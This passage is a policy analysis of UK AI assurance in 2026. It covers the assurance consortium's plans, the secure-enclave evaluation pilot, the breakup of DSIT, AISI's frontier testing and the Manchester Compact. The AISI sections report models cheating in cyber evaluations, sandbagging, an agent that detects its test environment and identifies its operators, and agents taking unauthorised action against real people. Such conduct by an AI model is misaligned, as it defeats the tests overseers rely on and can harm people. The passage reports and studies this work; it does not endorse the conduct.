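On balance, the centre was a defensible first purchase. Private firms will keep inventing tests if customers want them, but they have little reason to make their results comparable. The roadmap had also identified a shortage of places in Britain for collaborative research on assurance, and a centre meets that need better than a round of grants. Even so, DSIT appears to have paid for it with money it had advertised to others, and £500,000 is too little to find out what those others could have built. DSIT would have done better to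 split the money differently, with NPL publishing reference tasks and running comparisons while firms competed for a few million pounds to develop new tests. NPL could still do a smaller version of this under its contract. Another model is Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired assurance providers with organisations already using generative AI.

The centre and the grants would not change who chooses the assessor. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety rest on evaluations by developers or by assessors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which would go further than anything in the British plans.

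## June 2026: the consortium's code of ethics, skills framework and access map

The government set up NPL's Centre for AI Measurement to improve the tests that AI assurers use, and the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to improve the assurers themselves. It launched the consortium on 8 June 2026, nine months after DSIT promised one in the roadmap. Ministers also announced a £200 million fund that day to help businesses adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

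DSIT convened the BCS-led consortium for an initial one-year term. At the launch, BCS named Emma McGuigan, a technologist and BCS fellow, as chair. Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair.

BCS has since published a plan of work. Three of its five workstreams match the tasks in the roadmap: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assurers need from the companies they assess. BCS has added one on data standards and compatibility with other countries' credentials, and another on how the profession should grow.

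The group working on growth has to consider whether to certify assurers or register them, which DSIT left open. But the group writing the code is due to deliver a registration process in the same year, so the consortium could design a register before deciding whether it is the right choice. BCS calls a register the likely way for people to show that they follow the code, though its earlier description of the first year's work promised a code without a registration process.

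### The core group

The core group has six organisations and two independent experts. BCS and the Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), which represents people who work in quality management, are professional bodies. UKAS, BSI and NPL belong to the national quality infrastructure. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only research organisation. The experts are Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Adam Leon Smith, another BCS fellow.

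The core group includes no frontier developer and no company that specialises in testing models. It also does not include AISI, although techUK wrote that NPL and AISI "anchor" the roadmap's work on innovation and measurement. The consortium has observers and an industry advisory group below the core group. The advisory group is run by techUK, which wants to involve companies that build assurance tools and companies that buy AI. BCS and techUK have not published the names of the observers or the advisory group's members. A frontier developer or a specialist evaluator may well be among them, and AISI would be an obvious observer.

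The consortium has good reason to keep developers out of its core group, because assurers would be checking them. That reason does not apply to independent model evaluators. They know which skills they can't hire and which requests for access developers refuse, and the consortium needs to know both. It has some of this knowledge second-hand. Lara Groves, who co-wrote *Going pro?*, spoke for the Ada Lovelace Institute at the launch and said the Institute would help drive the workstreams.

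The members' launch statements suggest they see the job differently. BSI's chief executive wanted a way to tell "credible AI governance from unchecked claims", and CQI's wanted to base assurance on established quality management principles. Only NPL's, Peter Thompson, focused on measurement, calling for consistent, independent testing of claims about safety, robustness and performance. Press statements are weak evidence of what a committee will do, but most of the organisations in this group know far more about management systems than about testing models, so their skills framework will probably be better on governance audits than on model testing.

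### What a code of ethics can require

Under the consortium's plan, the code should cover behaviour, independence and accountability. Agreeing on these terms is easier than deciding what an assurer must do, or refuse to do, when a client would prefer otherwise.

The first issue is independence. A firm might advise the vendor of the application sorter on reducing bias, and a month later the vendor might ask it for a bias audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls such double roles a serious conflict of interest that may erode public trust. A code could ban them, impose a waiting period, or allow them if the audit report discloses them. A ban would protect the public most but also hurt small firms most, because many of them sell both advice and checking. If the code required only disclosure, a bias auditor could advise and check the same client, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids management-system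 certifiers from doing.

Disclosure alone would improve on much of the published work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of whole AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe research more than commercial practice. A code could easily fix the lack of disclosure by requiring every report to name the auditor, the client who paid, and any other business between them.

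Competence is harder to write a rule about, because hardly anyone has all the skills an AI audit might need. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) offers a workable rule, which is that a team lacking some expertise should state in its report how this limits the conclusions. A team with a statistician but no employment lawyer could report how much more often the sorter passes men than women, and add that it has not assessed whether the difference is lawful. This rule is better than a general duty to be competent because a reader can check whether the auditor has followed it.

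Disclosure of bad results is the most difficult part. An assessor may find a serious fault, and the client may release the product anyway and remind her of her confidentiality agreement. A code can require her to tell the client's board, refuse to sign a misleading summary and, if necessary, resign. Whether she may also tell a regulator or the public depends on the law and her contract. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, said in September that professionals must sometimes challenge things even when doing so is awkward (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). If the code requires such challenges from assurers, the consortium should also write a standard confidentiality exception for their contracts, so that the honest ones don't bear the legal risk alone.

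### Enforcing it without a register

Accountants who assess AI already have a code to follow and an institute that can discipline them, while data scientists doing the same work may not belong to any professional body. In June 2026 the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB) published a draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) for consultation. The draft restates the ethical obligations accountants already have when they develop, deploy or use AI tools.

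Without a register, the consortium's code would depend on others to enforce it. BCS and similar bodies could discipline members for breaches. Employers could write the code into staff contracts, and clients could include it in contracts with assurers. Client enforcement is weak, though, because the vendor gains if an auditor is too lenient with the sorter, while the applicants who lose out have no contract with the auditor.

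The government could strengthen the code considerably by hiring only assurers who have signed it. BCS describes the planned code as "government-backed", but ministers have not said that they will make signing it a condition of government assurance contracts.

A register would add one sanction, removal, which would hurt an assurer only if buyers checked the register before hiring. BCS wants registration to be mandatory for AI practitioners, ideally with chartered status. That would make removal a real punishment, but it would also bring business to BCS, which awards chartered status.

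Logan also cited a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. This suggests demand for a credential, but most BCS members are not AI assurers, and people who want certification may not want a body that can revoke it.

### What the Alan Turing Institute found about AI auditors

The skills framework has more research behind it than the code of ethics. Before publishing the roadmap, DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute to study the skills AI auditors need, using auditors as an example of assurance professionals in general. The government summarised the findings in the roadmap but did not give the study's method or sample. Readers therefore cannot judge how strong the evidence is for calling a skill essential, and the findings are best treated as informed opinion.

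According to the study, every AI auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector in which the system operates. Auditors must also be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. Beyond this common core, governance and technical roles need different strengths.

The common core is already demanding, and an auditor who knows recruitment well would still need to learn a new field before assessing software that reads medical scans. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports that Cari Miller, who runs an American centre for AI governance, made the same point at the institute's conference in May 2025. Miller divided the work into oversight, which examines an organisation's policies and how it carries them out; performance, which studies accuracy and robustness statistically; and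 design, which traces how data flow through a system and where there are gaps. Miller thought the performance work needed a data scientist, whereas an organisational psychologist might suit the governance work.

The study found no clear training route into AI auditing, which explains why firms struggle to recruit. Assurance firms train auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and few have practical value. Occupational standards, the official descriptions of what a job requires, include the skills but do not mention AI assurance or say which skills an assurer should combine. Courses in cyber security, data science, internal audit and software engineering each cover part of the work, as does the AI governance certificate of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

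In-house training favours big firms. Gareth James, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, told the ICAEW conference that an assurer should at least have used AI systems and helped build them. EY gives its staff that experience by trying out AI on its internal systems before offering it to clients. A four-person company that sells bias audits cannot do this on the same scale. In-house training also lets each firm define competence for itself.

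### Two auditors for the same sorter

The table sketches two jobs based on the study's findings. The tasks are illustrative, and the backgrounds come from the fields whose courses were considered relevant in the study.

| | Governance auditor | Technical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the application sorter | Did the vendor's managers identify the risks and act on them? | Does the sorter choose suitable people and treat groups fairly? |
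| Typical task | Trace one complaint from the applicant to the manager who dealt with it | Design a test, run it and estimate the error rates |
| What both must know | Risks and remedies, law and ethics, recruitment, effects on society | The same |
| What the role stresses | Leadership, strategy and other soft skills | Deep knowledge of complex AI systems |
| Likely background | Internal audit or AI governance | Data science, software engineering or cyber security |
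| Main gap to fill | Enough technical knowledge to notice a weak test report | Enough law and knowledge of hiring to test the right thing |

An experienced internal auditor could probably become a competent governance auditor within months, with a course on ISO/IEC 42001 and some supervised work, but the technical job would take longer to learn.

The consortium can draw on existing work for its skills framework. Its plan mentions SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, which employers in many countries use to describe computing jobs. SFIA separates three layers of AI assurance: controls that engineers build into a system, oversight by the people who set expectations and weigh risks, and independent audit. Under its guidance, auditors need to be able to question technical work in depth but should have no responsibility for running the system.

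SFIA also grades responsibility on seven levels. In SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for AI Assurance / AI Governance Role Archetypes*, someone at level 1 follows instructions under close supervision, someone at level 3 does varied work using standard methods, and someone at level 7 sets strategy. According to SFIA, a person contributes to governance work at level 4 and defines and leads it at level 5. The consortium could use such levels to stop a firm from presenting a trainee as a lead auditor.

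SFIA argues that reusing established skills such as audit, risk management and machine learning would spare employers a mess of competing AI-specific lists. This is persuasive for governance, where someone who moves from cyber security to AI can still use most of what they know. Reusing skills would also help British credentials fit with foreign ones. The drawback is in technical work, where "machine learning" at level 5 could describe someone who builds excellent models but has never tried to make one fail.

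The framework also has to distinguish general AI systems from narrower uses, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended, according to Computer Weekly. Someone assessing the sorter can learn about recruitment, but nobody can know every trade in which people will use a general-purpose model. This gives the consortium another reason to describe competence for teams as well as individuals.

Even a good framework would not solve some problems inside companies. In an April 2025 paper on people responsible for AI ethics and safety within firms, techUK found no agreement on where in the organisation they should work, what authority they should have or how they should deal with developers. An outside assurer would usually report to these people. If they cannot delay a release, the company may not act on the assurer's findings.

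### The information an assurer needs

A competent and honest assurer still can't do much if the company keeps the system from her. DSIT's roadmap named five kinds of information that an assurer may need:

- requirements that set the limits of what the system does and what it is for
- inputs and outputs, such as training data and the system's answers
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training)
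- arrangements for monitoring the system after release and for updating or repairing it
- documents describing how the company manages and governs it

DSIT described a range from minimal access, limited to relevant documents, to full "white box" access to the system's inner workings, but did not define the levels in between. The consortium's map is supposed to match each type of assurance work to the information it needs. The table shows what such a map might look like for the application sorter.

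| Access | What the assessor can do | What she can conclude | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Read policies, risk assessments and the vendor's test reports | The vendor has a process and has recorded results | Whether anyone follows the process, and how the sorter behaves |
| Documents, records and staff | Follow particular releases and complaints through the company | The vendor followed its process in the cases she sampled | Whether the vendor's tests were any good |
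| Use of the sorter | Submit test applications and compare the decisions | How the sorter behaves on those applications | Why it behaves that way, and what it does with very different ones |
| Use, plus data and logs | Compare test results with training data and real decisions | How it treats real applicants, and whether past hiring decisions could explain a bias | How the model itself produces a biased score |
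| White box | Examine the parameters and search systematically for failures | The likely cause of some faults, with better evidence on how widespread they are | Whether there are faults that her methods cannot detect |

Suppose the assessor submits 1,000 applications twice, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's. If the sorter always gives the same answer to the same application and its decision changes in 40 pairs, the name affects some decisions. She can find this out without access to the model's parameters. To advise the vendor on a remedy, she needs to know more about the cause, and the training data may help her more than the parameters.

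Assessors need access to the company, however much access they have to the model. A technical assessor could spend a month examining how the sorter works without learning that the vendor plans to replace the model next week. She also needs the update records to assess the product on sale.

The map also has to deal with supply chains, because many products now run on a large model that another company owns. If the sorter's vendor pays for access to such a model over the internet, it has no parameters to show an assurer, and even full access to its own software could leave most of the system closed. BCS plans guidelines for the firms that commission assurance, which here would be the vendor, not the model's developer. In June techUK wrote that the map would cover what assurers need "from their clients", but in the programme for its September meeting, techUK described it as covering what developers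 need to give. The second version would be far more useful for general-purpose models, but it would be much harder to get developers to accept it.

DSIT suggested three ways to improve access: government-backed guidelines, transparency standards, and technology that lets an outsider test a system without seeing its secrets. Its example of a standard was IEEE 7001, which it said "requires" all government-funded AI systems to meet transparency standards. That is an overstatement, because IEEE is an engineers' association and its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. AISI has tried the testing technology.

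### The secure-enclave pilot

When outsiders test a private model, one side usually gives up a secret. If the developer hands over its model, somebody could steal it. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, the developer could train the model on them and spoil the test. In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a method meant to protect both sides.

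The method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware. Data travel to it in encrypted form, and even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read them inside. The hardware also signs a record of the software it is running, and an outside service checks this record so that both sides know nobody has tampered with the program. This check is called attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the pilot worked on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud:

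1. Anthropic and AISI each put their material on their own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. The real materials were also stand-ins. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released to the public in 2019, took the place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset took the place of AISI's confidential questions.
2. A researcher studied the made-up versions and used them to write the code for the evaluation. The researcher then submitted the code with rules on what could go into the enclave, what could come out and when the code could run.
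3. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules. They could check the enclave through the attestation service. Both sides then signed the code without seeing each other's material.
4. The two servers sent their material to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the code ran. Only the researcher who had started the evaluation received the results. The system then shut down the enclave and removed whatever was left in it.

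The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues considered this the main finding, and wanted future research to look for ways to avoid the half-hour of negotiation.

A half-hour approval matters little for a fixed list of questions, but it matters more when an assessor changes her test each time the model behaves unexpectedly. If each revision took as long to approve as the pilot's code did, 50 revisions would need more than 22 hours of joint meetings. The assessor and developer could save time by approving a set of related tests in advance, but the developer would then have less control over what ran on its model.

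Trask and colleagues described other limits of the pilot. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. A large model needs many chips working together, and the timing of the traffic between them might leak secrets. Participants found the security information too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

Some later accounts overstate the pilot. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cites it among demonstrations that have brought routine outside scrutiny "within reach", and DSIT wrote in its roadmap that the three organisations had piloted secure enclaves for AI evaluation. Neither account mentions GPT-2 or the five rows of data. OpenMined is more careful, acknowledging in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test did not protect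 anyone's real confidential assets.

The method has since worked with real secrets on both sides, so DSIT's example from 2024 is out of date. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute used it to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Flash-Lite was the small, cheap member of a 2025 family of models, and the method has not yet been shown to work on the largest ones. The American standards institute NIST also has a research agreement with OpenMined to inform voluntary standards for AI evaluation. The consortium could draw on both the Flash-Lite tests and NIST's work.

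An assessor could in principle use an enclave for any test in the table above that involves running or examining a model. The 2024 pilot involved only asking the model questions and collecting its answers, as in ordinary use, but with the questions kept secret. An assessor could also write code to examine the parameters, but the developer would have to read and approve it, and may learn from it what kind of fault the assessor is looking for, even without seeing the questions. The assessor would also want proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

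Enclaves can ease a company's fear of losing trade secrets or handing over too much, but they don't help with companies that would rather ship their product or don't think their system is risky. For those companies, the guidelines would be the useful part of the consortium's work, if the government found a way to enforce them.

### Progress by December 2026

Industry was discussing the roadmap before the consortium existed. techUK's *Supporting the DSIT Trusted Third Party Assurance Roadmap* announced four workshops for May 2026, one on each of DSIT's actions. After the launch, most news of the consortium came from events. Logan told a technology conference in Edinburgh on 24 September that the consortium was helping to "build some of the foundations" of an emerging profession, in a field where people still used the word "assurance" in slightly different ways.

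Four days later techUK held its review meeting, *One year on*, in London. According to the programme, work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the access map. One session was to test the "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience, which suggests some kind of draft existed by then. Another was to identify the remaining obstacles to sharing information. techUK does not appear to have published the participants' conclusions.

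The programme for techUK's annual ethics conference, the *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* on 2 December, lists the consortium, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AISI among the institutions that the British digital ethics community had called for and got. It also lists, as an open question, whether AI assurance is the answer to building trust. It is healthy for techUK to ask this, since it runs the consortium's industry group, but the timing is awkward because the consortium is halfway through its term.

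As far as the public record shows, by early December the consortium had not published a draft of the code, the skills framework or the access map, or opened a formal consultation on any of them. BCS promised all three within the first year, which ends in June 2027, so the consortium is not yet late. But assurers outside the consortium will need a chance to object to rules that could determine who gets work. The consortium would have to publish its drafts by mid-February to hold a twelve-week consultation and leave a month for revisions before the deadline.

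## July to December 2026: frontier testing and assurance in separate departments

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT on 22 July 2026, six weeks after the launch of the consortium it had convened. He divided DSIT's work among three other departments. AISI, which tests frontier models, went to the Cabinet Office. The plan to build a market of private assurers probably went to BIST, the business department.

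By autumn, frontier AI had become a major subject in British politics. Ministers and MPs argued about AISI's powers, a possible AI law and an international agreement, but said little about private assurers.

### Who owns assurance policy

The UK government announced the changes in a fact sheet that does not mention AI assurance, so the last row of this table is an inference.

| Work of the former DSIT | New home |
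|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | BIST |
| Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI assurance policy and the consortium | Probably BIST |

The fact sheet also leaves out AI adoption by private business. Such adoption fits best in BIST too, because BIST's job is to support innovative firms from early research to expansion.

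Two facts suggest that BIST owns assurance policy. It is responsible for new and emerging industries, and DSIT had presented assurance as one of those. BIST also gave the government keynote at the November launch of NPL's Centre for AI Measurement. Official websites don't settle which department is responsible. The government still listed DSIT as the roadmap's publisher after updating the page on 2 November, and AISI still described itself as part of DSIT months after it had moved.

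DSIT's promises on training and on access to information fall due after the consortium finishes its work. Neither BIST nor the Cabinet Office appears to have publicly taken them on.

The main link between the two departments is Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends cabinet. He writes to MPs from the Cabinet Office, but both departments published his main speech on AI safety in October. He can settle a dispute between AISI and the officials responsible for assurance if somebody brings it to him, but he can't easily make two departments with separate budgets and priorities work together from day to day.

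### For and against breaking up DSIT

The government argued that technology is part of every industry and public service, so the work belongs in the departments where it can have the most effect. It put AI strategy at the centre of government because it considered AI urgent. A new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI would drive the strategy.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the risk that AI companies would lose control of their systems, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. He might have paid as much attention to the letter if AISI had stayed in DSIT, so this is only weak evidence for the new arrangement.

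One could also argue that the people who test AI should not work for the department that promotes it. BIST exists to help industries grow, and a poor test result might be unwelcome there. But the Cabinet Office's AI strategy is also meant to unlock growth, so the separation is only partial.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued against the reorganisation in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Dunlop wrote that DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned department, though it had struggled at first for influence across government and had only just recovered from its creation in 2023. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, matching salaries and lost working time, and they create uncertainty for the businesses and research institutions that deal with the department.

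Dunlop also argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments and a third department runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, because the digital service had struggled to achieve this from the Cabinet Office.

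The obvious drawback for assurance is its separation from AISI. In November 2024, DSIT promised to research new assurance techniques with AISI, then part of the same department. But while DSIT was still responsible for both assurance and AISI, it convened the consortium without AISI in its core group. The break-up has probably made this existing gap harder to close.

The split could also affect demand for assurance. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across the public sector, which gives it influence over what departments ask of their suppliers. If BIST is responsible for the code of ethics, the two departments would have to agree before the government could restrict its hiring to assurers who had signed it.

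### What AISI tests

AISI is the closest Britain has to an official assessor of frontier models. It dates from November 2023, and by October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan. That is far fewer than the 12,572 people DSIT counted in the assurance market, but few of those people test frontier models.

In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability. It would not normally test the application sorter, then, though it might test a model the sorter runs on. The institute also said that one reason for the state to do some of this work itself is that government evaluators can use national-security information that a private firm could not get.

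AISI's early tests included sets of several hundred questions that it scored automatically. It now also gives AI agents long tasks, such as a multi-step cyber attack on a simulated network. The results depend partly on how much computing power the tester lets the agent use. AISI found that raising the usual caps changed how capable models appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A private assessor working for a fixed fee would have to choose between spending more on computing power and running a cheaper test that could make a dangerous model look harmless.

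Much of AISI's recent work concerns alignment. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. In another project that month, it studied how a model's surroundings affect whether the model acts against its users' intentions. AISI has also tested the monitors that AI companies use to watch agents inside their own businesses.

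Some of AISI's most useful findings concern the ways such tests can fail. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Earlier, it compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In another experiment it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed test environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified AISI and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

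That last result is a serious problem for alignment assessment, because an assessor who says that the model behaved well in a simulation also needs evidence that it didn't recognise it as a simulation. Experience of governance audits would not prepare an assessor to gather that evidence.

AISI also funds outside research. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which other funders also support, had £27 million and was backing a first group of 60 projects. The £27 million is more than twice the £11 million that DSIT promised for innovation across AI assurance. The grants fund alignment research, which may produce methods that assessors can use later but does not directly increase the number of assessors.

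Testing also carries risks. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them. Assessors therefore evidently need to know how to contain a model as well as how to test it.

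### Access by consent

AISI can test models with published weights, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to test others. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for years, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new model from each company before release. It expanded its agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

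None of these companies is legally required to give AISI access to its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile this voluntary arrangement proved in September, when, according to Politico, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It would presumably have seen the models eventually, but even a short delay can defeat the purpose of a test before release, which is useful mainly because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back.

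Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees BIST, listed other weaknesses. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and the developer disagree about safety.

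Suppose AISI runs a model on 1,000 simulated tasks and sees it tamper with other people's software in five of them. AISI thinks the model is unsafe to release, and the developer thinks its monitoring will catch the problem. AISI can explain its view to the company and to ministers, but it has no power to stop the release. A law that gave AISI access but no other powers would not resolve this disagreement.

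Whether such a law would work depends partly on where the developers are. The committee noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then release the model later in Britain than elsewhere, and attackers abroad could still use it to harm people in Britain. If the American government told a company not to share a model, a British statute would put the company in a difficult position and might not get AISI the model.

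Voluntary access may also lead companies to share more, which its critics tend to overlook. Companies have shown AISI unreleased models and let it attack their internal monitors. They might share less if anything they showed could lead to an order against them. I expect this to matter most for informal help, such as an engineer explaining why a safeguard is weak, because a law can more easily make a company hand over a model than make its staff speak candidly.

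Working this closely with companies raises a question about AISI's independence. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings feed into its daily contact with developers and help to strengthen their safeguards. A certifier of AI management systems could not do this, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to advise the companies it certifies. The ban does not apply to AISI, which issues no certificates. But if the government wanted AISI to approve models formally, it would have to decide whether the same people could help improve a safeguard and then approve it.

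### The October paper on best practice

AISI began to move from testing models to describing how developers should build them. On 22 September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed three weeks later and sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent.

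AISI reasoned that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It was particularly concerned about risks that arise while a model is still in development. These risks are a problem for any scheme built around a test before release, because a company may already have used a new model on its own code and research for weeks by the time an outside tester sees it. A model that tampers with software could do so inside the company during that time.

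AISI wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort and work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

That order makes sense for methods that change every few months, and other parts of the assurance system grew in a similar way. UKAS could not accredit anyone to certify AI management systems until ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and accreditation then took nearly two more years. If AISI's practices became a standard, outside firms could check frontier developers against it.

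The weakness is that developers help define best practice and can decline to follow it. A company that finds a control expensive can argue that it is not yet best practice, and no one can overrule the company. Good practice can still spread without compulsion, since a company does not want to be the only one without a sensible safeguard. Voluntary adoption tends to fail when a safeguard would delay a release and a competitor has decided to do without it.

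### The argument over an AI law

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examines gaps in protection while an AI system is being designed, before it goes on sale and after people start using it. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems. Ministers had two months to respond, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

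Requiring model developers to carry out due diligence too would help where a product runs on another company's model, a problem that the consortium's access map cannot solve alone. The developer would need its own evidence and might hire an assurer to produce it. However, the scheme's main new authority would be a public regulator, and any work for private assurers would be a side effect.

The government did not commit to regulation or rule it out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to the AI minister about regulation on 16 September. The minister replied a week later that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject but had written an article about it for *The Times* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

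Narayan (2026) went a little further on 12 October at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said the government would not rely on law alone. He compared AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first.

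The comparison is a good argument for AISI, but it is odd coming from a government with no AI bill. The early factory laws failed for lack of inspectors, whereas Britain has more than a hundred experts on frontier AI and no law for them to enforce. Narayan's example also concerns state inspectors, while the assurance roadmap relies on firms that the inspected company would choose and pay.

The business committee opened its own inquiry the next day. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

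In its November report, the committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three directly concern outside assessment: AISI has no statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and the government cannot restrict or halt a release. The others include no mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee thought no single measure would be enough and suggested combining targeted laws with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

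The committee usefully treated access and verification as separate gaps. AISI could have a legal right to test every frontier model and still lack the staff to check every claim a developer makes about its monitoring, security and training. Verification on that scale might need outside firms. The committee also wrote that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. This was the most favourable comment about the industry in the autumn debate, but it concerned growth and assigned firms no duties.

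### The Manchester Compact

On 29 November, AISI's directors gave the government its most direct warning so far, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages Burnham read to MPs, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

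Burnham responded the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he proposed to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
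- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to testing.

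The first principle is close to a definition of alignment, and the third would have outsiders check developers' work towards it. Together they come closer to alignment assessment of frontier models than anything in the 2025 roadmap. But they are proposals for a negotiation that has barely started, between governments that disagree about AI. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, so the domestic law that MPs had asked for may have to wait.

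Waiting is defensible because most frontier developers are abroad, and rules that the United States accepted would bind more of them than a British law could. But AISI's 17 days without access showed how little control Britain has over American decisions. A domestic law could also settle matters that don't need a treaty, such as what AISI may do with its findings.

### Who the independent experts would be

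None of these proposals gives private assurance firms a definite role. The compact's third principle comes closest, because a firm could count as an independent expert. However, a non-profit such as METR could also count, as could AISI, whose services Burnham offered to the companies in the same announcement.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of the experts being "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). His office left this detail out of its summary. The idea had been circulating since September, when the heads of frontier companies committed to hosting such assessors.

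*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains what this could involve. Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside, shortly before release. Embedded evaluators would have much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. GovAI recommended that they start by assessing how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising serious concerns.

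Embedding assessors would combine frontier testing and assurance, which the British plans tend to keep apart. An embedded assessor could see a model tamper with software in a test, find out which manager heard about it, and check a month later whether anyone had acted. She could also ask why a test was dropped, which is hard to learn from a questionnaire or a sealed enclave.

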